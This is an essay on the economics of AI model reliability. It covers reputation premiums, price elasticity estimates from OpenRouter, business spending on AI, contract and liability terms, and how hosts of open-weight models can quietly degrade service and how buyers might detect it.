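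The necessary premium rises in proportion as customers become less likely to notice poor quality. If they have a 0.1% chance of noticing each week, the lowest honest price in the example is $14. Shapiro lists several things that weaken reputation, including long delays before customers see the quality they got, rare purchases, and customers who are slow to change their minds about a firm. Businesses that use an API buy from it thousands of times a day, so they have many chances to notice ordinary faults, but a fault that appears once in a million requests may still go unnoticed for a long time.

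Paying for quality also protects it only if customers can tell which firm to blame for a bad product. Klein and Leffler note that when they can't, every firm in the industry shares the lost sales, so each has a reason to let quality slip. This can happen with open-weight models when an app sends each request to whichever host is cheapest at the moment. A user who gets a bad answer is likely to blame the app or the model's developer, and the host that degraded the model may keep its business.

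A short product life reduces what the seller has to lose. Suppose the business has a fixed chance, h, of ending after any given week for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a rival's better model. The r in the condition then becomes (r + h)/(1 − h). If the business lasts 16 weeks on average, like the lead in the earlier examples, h is 1/16, and the effective r rises from 0.2% to about 6.9% a week.

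| Lowest price that keeps the provider honest | Customers always notice (d = 1) | Customers have a 2% chance a week (d = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Business continues indefinitely | $10.004 | $10.20 |
| Business lasts 16 weeks on average | $10.14 | $16.88 |

To protect quality, customers must pay a markup of 2% if detection is slow but the business is permanent, and 1.4% if the business is short-lived but detection is immediate. If detection is slow and the business is short-lived, the markup rises to 69%, because most cuts would go unnoticed before the business ended. Customers with a 2% chance of noticing a cut each week have only a 28% chance of noticing it within 16 weeks.

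The price of $16.88 is probably too pessimistic for a large developer, because its reputation covers more than one model. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers punish a firm across its whole product line, cutting the quality of one product puts the sales of all of them at risk. A business that finds its Claude model has been degraded is unlikely to trust the next Claude. The top row of the table therefore describes an established developer better, while the bottom row fits a struggling start-up, or a host whose customers choose again each day by price.

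A price premium is less likely to protect quality if a company expects the competition to end soon. If everyone knows which period will be a firm's last, no premium works, because the firm will cheat in that period. Buyers then expect it to cheat in the period before as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so they don't trust it now. Klein and Leffler find that an uncertain end date can prevent this. Askell and colleagues raise a related worry that, if AI progress is very fast, responsible development may be more like a game that companies play once than one they play repeatedly. A developer that expects to build a decisive AI system within two years has less reason to worry about what its API customers will think in five years.

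A legal minimum on quality can lower the price needed to sustain a reputation. In Shapiro's model, raising the minimum reduces what firms can save by cheating. If the worst legal service in the example cost $9 to provide instead of $8, the price in the bottom right of the table would fall from $16.88 to $13.44. Shapiro found that some minimum standard is worthwhile even if no buyer is ever fooled, although it hurts people who want something cheaper and worse.

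### Quality that buyers can see

All this suggests that markets protect only the quality that customers can see and that hurts them when it is missing. Of the four parts of reliability, uptime is the easiest to see, because software records a failed request immediately. Customers have more trouble noticing that a model has changed slightly, or that an agent did something it wasn't supposed to and left no trace. Competition might therefore shift a provider's effort from hidden quality to visible quality without reducing total effort.

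English hospitals seem to have let quality decline in the 1990s where buyers could not easily see it. Hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies and doctors that bought care for patients, and these buyers could see prices and waiting times much more easily than death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals with more and fewer rivals from 1991 to 1999. Where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more patients died after heart attacks. The researchers concluded that hospitals in competitive areas had let unmeasured quality decline to shorten waiting times.

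Competition had the opposite effect after a reform in 2006, when hospitals received a fixed price for each treatment and patients could choose where to go. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that death rates then improved more where hospitals had more rivals. A 10% fall in a standard index of market concentration went with a fall of about 3% in the death rate after heart attacks, and hospitals didn't spend more.

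The condition above may explain this. When prices are fixed, hospitals can't compete away their margin by cutting prices, so they still gain from attracting another patient. But patients and their doctors also had better information by 2006, and the two studies can't show how much of the change was due to that. AI providers set their own prices and often negotiate discounts, so their pricing is more like that of hospitals in the 1990s.

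Fixed prices don't always protect quality. When firms can't compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers want. This can improve hospital care, because patients want to survive, but it can also lead garages to pass cars that pollute too much, because the drivers want them to pass.

Better information can make hidden quality visible. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades. They estimated that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. They reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

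The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades arrived, and that illness then fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The original study is still useful evidence that customers will respond to a simple public score, but weak evidence that the food became safer. A safety grade for AI models could have a similar problem if developers learned to do well on the test without making the models safer.

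### Competition among the developer's customers

Many people who use an AI model never deal with its developer. A travel agency, for example, might pay for access to a model and build a chatbot for its customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency takes the blame. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses this example to study who in the supply chain pays for safety.

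The model has one developer and several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or fines, but cost the developer nothing directly.

An agency's cost per unit sold is:

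a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is how much accidents would add to that cost with only the baseline training. The agency collects k pieces of safety data and the developer n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data is less relevant to the agency's particular job. A higher β means accidents fall faster as the data grows.

An agency keeps adding data until the next piece costs more than it saves. Its safety level k + n^ρ is then (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a piece of data and A is how much the agency's profit rises when its costs fall. Competition affects safety through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. Much of its gain is a loss to the other agencies, and a manager running the whole industry for profit wouldn't count that part. Competing agencies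 therefore spend more on safety than such a manager would choose.

With m agencies whose services are similar to a degree γ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), Tsoy's formulas make the competitive value of A larger than the industry's by a factor of:

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

If there are five agencies, γ is 0.5 and β is 1, the factor is 2.33 and each agency chooses a safety level 53% higher than the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

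With the same values, the agencies' safety level is about 3% below the level that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' benefit from the service, so by this measure they spend too little on safety. If γ is 0.8, which makes the agencies closer substitutes, their safety level is about 9% above it. The measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to travellers themselves.

More competitors can also reduce safety. In the example, when the number of agencies rises from two to ten, the safety level each would choose falls by a third, because each agency sells less and so saves less from every improvement. With enough agencies, the developer may find it worthwhile to do all the safety training itself, and the total level of safety then rises as more agencies are added. Competition among agencies makes them spend more on safety than the industry would like, but adding an agency doesn't necessarily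 make anyone safer.

One round of safety training by the developer improves the model for every agency, so it can cost much less than having each agency do the work separately. But the developer pays for the training before it bargains over fees, and each agency then keeps part of the benefit. With equal bargaining power and a flat fee, the developer gets half of the benefit. With a fee per token, as in most API contracts, it gets only 43% in the five-agency example.

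The effect on safety training can be large. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the agencies still add some safety data of their own. A developer that gets half the benefit collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, and one that gets 43% collects 18%. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone and has no way to pay, through the bargaining, for a benefit they would all share.

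Tsoy's result supports part of the claim that customers will pay for safety. Businesses that would take the blame for a chatbot's mistakes have good reason to pay for an AI model that makes fewer of them, and competition among those businesses can strengthen that reason. The result is much weaker evidence about competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because Tsoy's main model has only one developer. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a version with several developers, in which competition lowers their fees but doesn't change their spending on safety, provided that customers find it costly to switch. Tsoy's model doesn't contradict the racing models of the previous section, because nobody in it can gain by releasing early.

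Two other assumptions make the market look better at protecting safety. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful, so the analysis leaves out the conflict that arises when safeguards block or weaken answers for honest customers. It also covers only "lower-impact errors", such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which decline steadily as developers add training data. It explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

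### Harm that doesn't cost the customer anything

In the reputation condition, d is the chance that customers both notice a cut and leave because of it. Some safeguards protect only outsiders, such as a filter that stops the model from helping someone make a weapon. If a provider removes such a filter, customers may notice, but most have no commercial reason to leave, and those who found it annoying may buy more. For this kind of safeguard, d is close to zero, and no price premium is high enough to protect it. A profitable provider can afford the filter more easily than a struggling one, but being profitable gives it no reason to keep the filter.

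An agent that breaks into other people's computers is bad for the customer too, but a product can work exactly as the customer wants and still harm others. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a government could use to suppress political speech. The seller may dislike that use, but unless the law makes it pay for the harm, the safeguards may cost more than they earn. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition for this reason.

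Making companies pay for such harm gives them a reason to prevent it, but the details of the law matter. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the agencies to the developer changes only the access fee, which rises to cover it. New liability for harm that nobody was paying for generally increases safety spending, as long as that spending can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra liability mainly makes the business less profitable and may reduce safety spending. A company also can't pay more than it has, so if a firm worth $100 billion takes a risk that could do $1 trillion of damage, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount.

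However, companies don't act only for profit. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, since the people who run and staff AI companies also care about what their products do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this. It reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Probably few customers were asking for those safeguards. Twelve companies also published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of their most capable models. The companies may have acted out of fear of regulation or scandal as well as conscience, and most of these efforts were voluntary, so a company under enough pressure could drop them.

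Public information about this kind of risk is limited. Chakravorti found little about it in Anthropic's filing for its share sale, and argued that AI needs a second prospectus, written for the public, alongside the one the law requires for investors.

Anthropic's filing also suggests how far a company that sells itself on safety will go alone. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but will deliberately slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve themselves. Customers may well pay Anthropic more for a model that reports its work honestly, but they have little reason to pay it to delay training the next one, and rivals could offer them something better in the meantime.

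## Do buyers pay more for reliable models?

A reputation for quality is worth keeping only if customers will pay more than the cheapest seller charges. How much more they should pay depends on how much a mistake costs them and how often they catch mistakes in time.

### What a mistake costs the buyer

Suppose a business is choosing between a cheap model that costs $0.05 per task and gets 90% of tasks right, and an expensive one that costs $0.50 and gets 97% right. If the business can spot every failure at no cost and try again, it should compare the cost per finished task. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a research note for investors, recommends the same measure. A finished task costs 5.6 cents with the cheap model and 51.5 cents with the expensive one, so the cheap model is a much better buy even though it fails more than three times as often.

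Now suppose the business never notices a failure, and each one costs it L dollars. The expected cost of a task is then:

- cheap model: 0.05 + 0.10 × L
- expensive model: 0.50 + 0.03 × L

These are equal when L is 0.45/0.07, or about $6.43. If an unnoticed failure costs more than that, the expensive model is better value.

Most buyers catch some failures and miss others. Suppose a free automatic check catches a share f of the failures, and the model tries those tasks again. If c is the price of an attempt and q is the success rate, the expected cost of a task is:

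(c + (1 − q)(1 − f)L) / (1 − (1 − q)f)

| Share of failures caught | The expensive model pays if a missed failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | $6.43 |
| 50% | $12 |
| 90% | $58 |
| 99% | $574 |

Buyers who have a good way to check a model's output can therefore get much of the benefit of a reliable model at a lower price. Programmers can often run tests on a model's code, but someone who asks for a summary of a contract may have to read the contract to check it. If a person has to check every attempt and catches every failure, the expensive model costs less overall once each check costs more than $5.74, or about six minutes of work at $60 an hour.

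Paying customers may not protect quality, because those with the most reason to pay extra for reliability are the ones who can't check a model's work, so they can't easily tell whether they are getting what they paid for. Customers who can check the work will notice if it gets worse, but they have the least reason to pay extra for reliability.

The example assumes that a second attempt succeeds as often as the first. If the cheap model keeps failing at the same tasks, a business that can spot the failures can send only those to the expensive model. It then pays about 10 cents per task on average and uses the expensive model for only a tenth of the work. The expensive model's advantage also shrinks as cheap models improve. If the cheap model's success rate rises to 95%, an unnoticed failure has to cost $22.50 before the expensive model is worth its price.

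Reliability matters more on long jobs. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, the cheap model finishes 35% of jobs and the expensive one 74%. The expensive model costs $4.50 more per job, and is worth the extra money if an unnoticed failure costs more than $11.58. That threshold is 2.6 times the extra price, compared with 14 times for a single task. Customers who give long jobs to agents should therefore be more willing to pay for a model that rarely makes mistakes, unless they can check the work after each step.

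### How strongly use responds to price

If buyers valued reliability highly, many would stay with a reliable model when its price rose. Economists measure how buyers respond to price with the price elasticity, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% price increase. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price cut raises use by about 5%. If the elasticity is below −1, a price cut raises the seller's revenue.

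The main public estimates use data from OpenRouter. Two are from 2025, one by Aubakirova and colleagues and the other by Demirer and colleagues. The third is from *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a study from New York University's business school. The last two rows of the table show elasticities calculated from the results of a summer 2026 sale, which OpenRouter describes in *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*.

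| Source | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, open and closed | −0.05 to −0.07 |
| Demirer and colleagues, simplest estimate | Hosts of open-weight models, whichever model they sell | −0.55 |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred estimate | Hosts of the same open-weight model | −1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of similar models from one developer, week by week | −0.78 |
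| OpenRouter, GPT-5.6 Terra | The same model before and during the sale | about −1.9 |
| OpenRouter, GPT-5.6 Luna | The same model before and during the sale | about −1.1 |

The estimates differ mainly because they compare different things. A comparison across models hides much of the effect of price, because better models cost more and also attract more use. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and still drew about 50% more use. That does not show that Anthropic could double its price without reducing use. The near-zero figure means that price explains little about which models are popular, and the researchers did not claim to have measured cause and effect.

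Demirer and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight files. Their estimate roughly doubled when they accounted for differences between models. Their preferred estimate also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and day-to-day changes in each model, but it is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to −1.5.

OpenRouter's software may produce much of this response, because its default inverse-square rule sends more traffic to cheaper hosts. For a host with a tenth of a model's traffic, that rule alone gives an elasticity of −1.8. If 60% of the traffic followed the default rule and everyone else ignored price, the overall figure would be −1.08, almost exactly what Demirer and colleagues found. They warn that routing could account for some of the price sensitivity. A host that raises its price loses business either way,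 but the default rule routes traffic by price and recent outages, not by customers' judgments of answer quality.

Lisk wanted to include closed models, whose prices rarely change. Only about 0.02% of the price variation in the data came from individual models changing price. Lisk therefore sorted each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value groups and tracked the average price customers paid in each. That average can fall because customers move to a cheaper model within the group, even if no list price changes. To reduce this problem, Lisk predicted prices from the number and quality of competing products.

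The elasticity in this kind of model is:

α × (1/(1 − σ) − (σ/(1 − σ)) × g − s)

Here α measures sensitivity to price, σ measures how far customers who leave a product stay within the same category (open or closed), g is the product's share of its category, and s is its share of the whole market. Lisk estimated α at −0.211 and σ at 0.78, which gives an elasticity of −0.80 for a product with 20% of its category and 5% of the market. Nobody knows the size of the whole market, so Lisk assumed it was twice the use seen on OpenRouter. If it was only 1.5 times that use, the average elasticity would change from −0.78 to −1.10.

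Another result from the same study depends less on that assumption. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of another product in the same category rose by about 1.3% on average, while use of a product in the other category rose by less than 0.1%. By this estimate, a closed-model developer faced much stronger competition from another closed-model developer than from cheap open-weight models. But the data end in February 2026, and open-weight models improved a lot after that.

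The summer sale gives the most direct evidence, because the models stayed the same while their prices fell. OpenRouter sold GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August. Three days into the sale, OpenAI cut its list prices, which brought the total discount to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. If the mix of input and output stayed the same, customers spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra as before and 1.4 times as much on Luna. About three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other developers.

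Terra and Luna had launched only on 9 July, so some of that growth could be ordinary take-up of new models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, launched on the same day and stayed at full price until 17 August, which makes it a reasonable control up to that date. Its use rose by only 11%, but that still shows that its customers did not leave in large numbers, even though for much of the sale Sol cost five times as much per token as Terra and 50 times as much as Luna. They were evidently paying for something the cheaper models lacked.

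OpenRouter also reports that 32% of customers who used the discounted models kept using them in the six days after the sale. This doesn't show that they would have paid the original price, because OpenAI's list-price cuts were still in effect. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in showing that discounts work.

All these estimates probably understate how much customers respond over a year or more. A seller facing an elasticity of −0.78 could raise its price by 10% and take in about 2% more money while serving fewer requests. Yet OpenAI cut prices in 2026, which suggests it expected a stronger response in the long run or feared losing customers to rivals. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives a platform-wide elasticity measure of 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth quarter up to mid-November. These figures are hard to compare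 with the others because platform-wide growth can include new customers and new kinds of work.

None of the estimates separates reliability from capability. A customer who pays more for Sol may want fewer mistakes, or may have a problem that Terra can't solve at all. Separating the two would require models of equal ability that differ in consistency. The comparison between hosts comes closest, because the hosts run the same model files. Demirer and colleagues found that more expensive hosts delivered text faster, but found no statistically significant link between price and the other service attributes they tested. This is evidence that customers pay for speed, but only weak evidence that they don't pay for much else, because they may be unable to see the other attributes.

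### Why closed models keep most of the money

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average while costing six times as much as open ones. Closed models led by only about 10% on important benchmarks, and the best open models typically caught up within months. Some customers used a closed model when an open one scored higher and cost less. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in such cases would have saved buyers across the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025.

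That sum could pay for a lot of work on reliability, but customers may have been paying for something else. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons, including switching costs, brand loyalty and distrust of foreign models, and they could not tell these apart. A bank that avoids a Chinese model because of its origin pays the same premium as one that avoids it after finding errors. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software and so has an interest in the finding that buyers underuse open models.

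OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. These figures imply that customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models.

Part of that gap arises because agents reread the same material dozens of times, mostly from the cache, where a token costs about an eighth as much as ordinary input. Customers who used open-weight models for such jobs would show a low average price per token even if the list prices were closer. Still, many buyers evidently decided that a cheaper model was good enough for bulk work and kept paying for a closed one for other work. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, described the same division in August, when six models handled 80% of OpenRouter's volume at about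 77% of the best models' performance and a fortieth of the price of Claude Fable 5.

If buyers were paying mainly to avoid mistakes, they would pay most where mistakes do most damage. The records only partly fit this pattern. In 2025 Aubakirova and colleagues found above-average prices for work in health, finance and academia, and suggested that accuracy and reliability mattered more there. But marketing was also expensive, and legal work was cheap. Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, which aims to move web pages up in search results, and $0.16 for legal work. An error in a contract usually costs more than an error in a web page. Perhaps lawyers check the output, or OpenRouter's legal customers mostly give models simple jobs. Either explanation would fit the break-even example, but we can't tell from the price alone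 how much the customers cared about reliability.

### What businesses bought in 2026

OpenRouter mainly serves app makers, while Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, records what a broader group of American businesses pays for AI. Ramp's customers lean towards technology firms, and it profits when companies worry about their spending. But payment records are better evidence than surveys, in which buyers can praise quality without paying for it.

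Businesses at first moved towards expensive models. The Star-Telegram reported that premium models' share of businesses' token costs rose from 5.7% in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026. It also reported that employees often chose a stronger model for its quality without the company noticing. Some of the apparent willingness to pay may therefore have come from employees who didn't see what the models cost.

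Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in September. The share of tokens going to the most capable models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, which was still higher than at the start of July. Some companies told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default for everyone because these performed well enough. Switching to cheaper models can lower the average price even when list prices stay the same.

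The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also said, in a statement that Tunguz quotes, that it was sending requests to cheaper models where appropriate and had in some cases kept costs roughly flat while its use of AI grew exponentially. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to its most powerful model. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) said that customers lately seemed much more interested in price.

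Most of these businesses stayed with the large American developers. The growth came from models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, and Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used open-source models. Ramp identified these businesses by their use of routing services, which also sell closed models, so the true share was probably lower. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic from Chinese competition. A business that moves from Opus to Sonnet gives up some capability but keeps the supplier, the contract and the supplier's safeguards. Such a move is a milder form of price pressure than a switch to the cheapest host of an open-weight model.

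Most spending also went to the most capable models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% the month before, even as the average price per token fell by 21%. YipitData, which sells market data, reported around June that large cloud customers were sending more of their tokens to expensive models. It attributed this to reliability, performance, governance and trust in the vendor. Its spending data can show which models customers chose, but not which of these reasons mattered.

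Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 suggests that customers will put up with poor uptime for a model they want. Ramp described weeks of frequent outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's results, around the time Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers. Anthropic's share kept rising, from 43.5% of businesses in July to 44.8% in October. But Anthropic responded to the complaints by resetting customers' usage limits and signing a deal with SpaceX for more computing power. Customers may have stayed because they saw it fixing the problem, or because they had already built their systems around Claude. In either case, several bad weeks did Anthropic much less damage than the permanent loss of every customer in Klein and Leffler's theory.

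A small group of buyers has most of the influence over what developers do. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. The typical firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee each month, compared with $16.32 at the typical firm overall. Most of the group are technology, finance and technical service companies backed by venture capital. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

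These engineers are good at noticing when a model gets worse, which helps smaller customers who use the same service. But they can also test much of what a model writes, so by the break-even example they don't need to pay much to avoid ordinary failures. They probably buy expensive models mainly to do harder work. In customer service, however, a wrong answer may reach the public before anyone checks it. Customer service rose from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October, but Kharazian expects this work to go to cheaper and faster models. If that happens, the fastest-growing group of buyers will spend less on reliability than the possible damage would justify.

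### What contracts promise

Buyers can also protect themselves through contracts, but they mostly rely on their freedom to leave. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, according to the company's share-sale filing. Anthropic can therefore lose a customer to a rival's price cut as easily as to a fault of its own.

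Service-level agreements usually cover uptime and compensate customers with credits against their bills. Suppose a contract promises 99.9% uptime each month and credits customers 10% of their bill if the provider misses the target. Anthropic reported 99.46% uptime for its API last summer, which is equivalent to about four hours of downtime a month. With that much downtime, a customer with a $10,000 monthly bill would get a $1,000 credit under this contract. If the downtime idled 50 employees whose time costs $60 an hour, the customer would lose about $12,000. Once the provider had missed the target, further outages that month would cost it nothing more under the contract. A confident wrong answer also counts as uptime, because the service responded.

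Customers can pay for faster or more readily available service. LLM Gateway, which resells access to models, lists a priority tier for GPT-5.6 at twice the standard price and a "flex" tier at half. Priority therefore costs four times as much as flex, but the model is the same, so a customer who needs fewer wrong answers has to buy a different model or check the work. Figures on how many businesses choose each tier would be better evidence of the value of prompt service than any of the elasticities.

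Business software contracts also commonly disclaim any promise that the output is correct and cap the supplier's liability, typically at the fees paid over the previous year. If a bank pays $1 million a year under such a contract and a faulty agent costs it $20 million, it can recover at most $1 million. The bank therefore has a strong reason to choose carefully, but the provider's main reason to prevent the error is the risk of losing the bank's business.

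Liability to outsiders can change which model a business buys. Suppose each failure costs the business $3 and people outside the sale $30. If the business counts only its own costs, the cheap model from the earlier example costs $0.35 per task and the expensive one $0.59, so it buys the cheap one. When outsiders' losses are included, the cheap model costs $3.35 per task and the expensive one $1.49, so a law that made the business pay for all the damage would lead it to buy the expensive one.

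Insurance can remove the incentive to pay for reliability. If an insurer pays 90% of the $33 loss, the business bears only $3.30 and goes back to the cheap model, unless the insurer charges more for using it. Insurers have begun to limit their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose insurer adopts such a clause has more reason to pay for reliability. An insurer that covered the harm and set its prices by how well each model performed would encourage reliability more, because it could compare failures across many customers.

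Governments can ask for more than most buyers can, though they don't always ask for safety. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. It also told them to ask vendors for documents such as system cards, in which developers report the tests they ran. This gives developers a commercial reason to publish such documents, but less of one to test for dangers the government hasn't asked about.

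### Customers who want fewer safeguards

Some customers will pay more for a model that refuses less. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay and storytelling made up over half of the use of open-weight models in 2025, and their roleplay category includes adult content. Price may explain much of this, since people who chat for fun watch their costs. But anyone can remove an open-weight model's filters, so a closed-model developer with strict filters may lose some of these customers whatever it charges.

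In 2026 the US Defense Department objected to safeguards on Anthropic's Claude, which it wanted to use for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a step that also threatened its sales to defence contractors. Anthropic sued.

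OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, which looks like the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described. But OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so the two companies may have differed more over who enforces the limits than over the limits themselves. The dispute still shows that a buyer can punish a supplier for a safeguard, and that the punishment can go far beyond losing one contract.

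Anthropic's other customers did not follow the government, and its lead among the businesses in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* was still growing in July. Those businesses had little use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so the limits did not hurt them, and some may have seen the refusal as a sign that Anthropic keeps its word. A filter that blocked their everyday work would be a harder test of how much restriction they will accept.

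## Can buyers tell when reliability has been cut?

Customers can't leave a provider over a drop in quality until they notice it, which is hard when the model's name and price stay the same. The provider knows which model it ran, at what precision and for how long, but the customer sees only the output and the bill. Economists call this moral hazard, a situation in which one party can profit from actions that the other can't observe.

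Buyers have trouble checking even the number of tokens they are billed for. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. The customer couldn't prove that the model had produced only two. The example shows what providers could gain by misreporting, but it isn't evidence that any do.

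### How a service gets worse at the same price

Storing a model at lower precision saves a host money because the model needs fewer chips. A model made of 400 billion numbers takes up 800 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per number, which fills ten 80-gigabyte chips. At 4 bits per number, it fits on three. Some developers design their models to run at low precision, so a 4-bit copy isn't always degraded. But a host that compresses a 16-bit model without lowering its price keeps the savings.

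Substituting a smaller model can save even more. If a model costs $2 per million tokens to run and the host secretly sends a fifth of the requests to one that costs $0.20, the host's average cost falls by 18%. Some substitution is disclosed. Anthropic, for example, is open about sending flagged questions to weaker models.

A seller's incentive to shorten a model's default reasoning depends on how customers pay. API customers pay for reasoning tokens, so shortening the reasoning reduces the seller's revenue. At Fable 5.2's rates, Anthropic loses 4 cents in sales for every 1,000 output tokens cut. That is a bad deal for the seller unless it is short of chips and can sell the freed capacity to someone else. On a flat monthly subscription, the seller saves money on every token the model doesn't generate, so subscribers have more reason than API customers to suspect that the default has been changed.

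A host can also shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The host has to keep working data in memory for every token in a conversation, so a shorter window lets it serve more customers with each chip. This doesn't affect customers with short prompts, but the model may be unable to read the end of a 300-page contract.

Faults in the software that runs the model don't directly save the seller money, and they may drive customers away. But spending less on the tests that would catch them does save money, so accidental faults can still have an economic cause.

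### The same models from 29 providers

Open-weight models make it possible to compare sellers of the same product. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 providers of models such as DeepSeek and Qwen in the last quarter of 2025. They used price lists, request logs and timing measurements from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests among hosts.

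Most list prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price, but service varied much more. Some providers that handled over a million calls had slow responses in fewer than 0.3% of them, while others with less traffic had slow responses in nearly 5%. Li and colleagues don't publish the cut-off for a slow response, so these figures are more useful for comparing providers than for judging any one provider's speed. Context windows also differed between providers.

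Some hosts answered failed requests with an empty message and the status code that normally signals success. The customer's software then can't tell a failure from a blank answer and may not try again. Such failures could also go uncounted in uptime figures based on these codes.

Price was therefore a poor guide to service, but customers could have measured most of these differences by timing the responses. The researchers did not test whether the answers were equally good or whether each host ran the model it advertised. For several models, responses started sooner at the end of the study than when the hosts first listed them, which is some evidence that hosts do not attract customers and then let the service decline. However, switching to lower precision could also have made responses faster.

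Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that the choice of host matters. About 89% of the requests were domestic Chinese ones, and the hosts that American companies use may differ.

### Testing whether two models are the same

Comparing answers is harder than comparing speeds, because a model can respond differently each time to the same prompt. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a way to deal with this in 2024, under the name Model Equality Testing. Li and colleagues recommend a test of this kind before anyone claims that two hosts serve the same model. It works as follows:

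1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the settings, such as the maximum length of an answer.
2. Send each prompt several times to the host and several times to a reference copy, run from the developer's published files.
3. Score the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt, for example by the share of positions where both have the same character.
4. Calculate how much more alike the answers are within each set than between the two sets.
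5. Shuffle the answers between the sets at random many times and repeat the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the host's model differs from the reference.

The quantity in the fourth step is:

D = similarity within host's answers + similarity within reference answers − 2 × similarity between them

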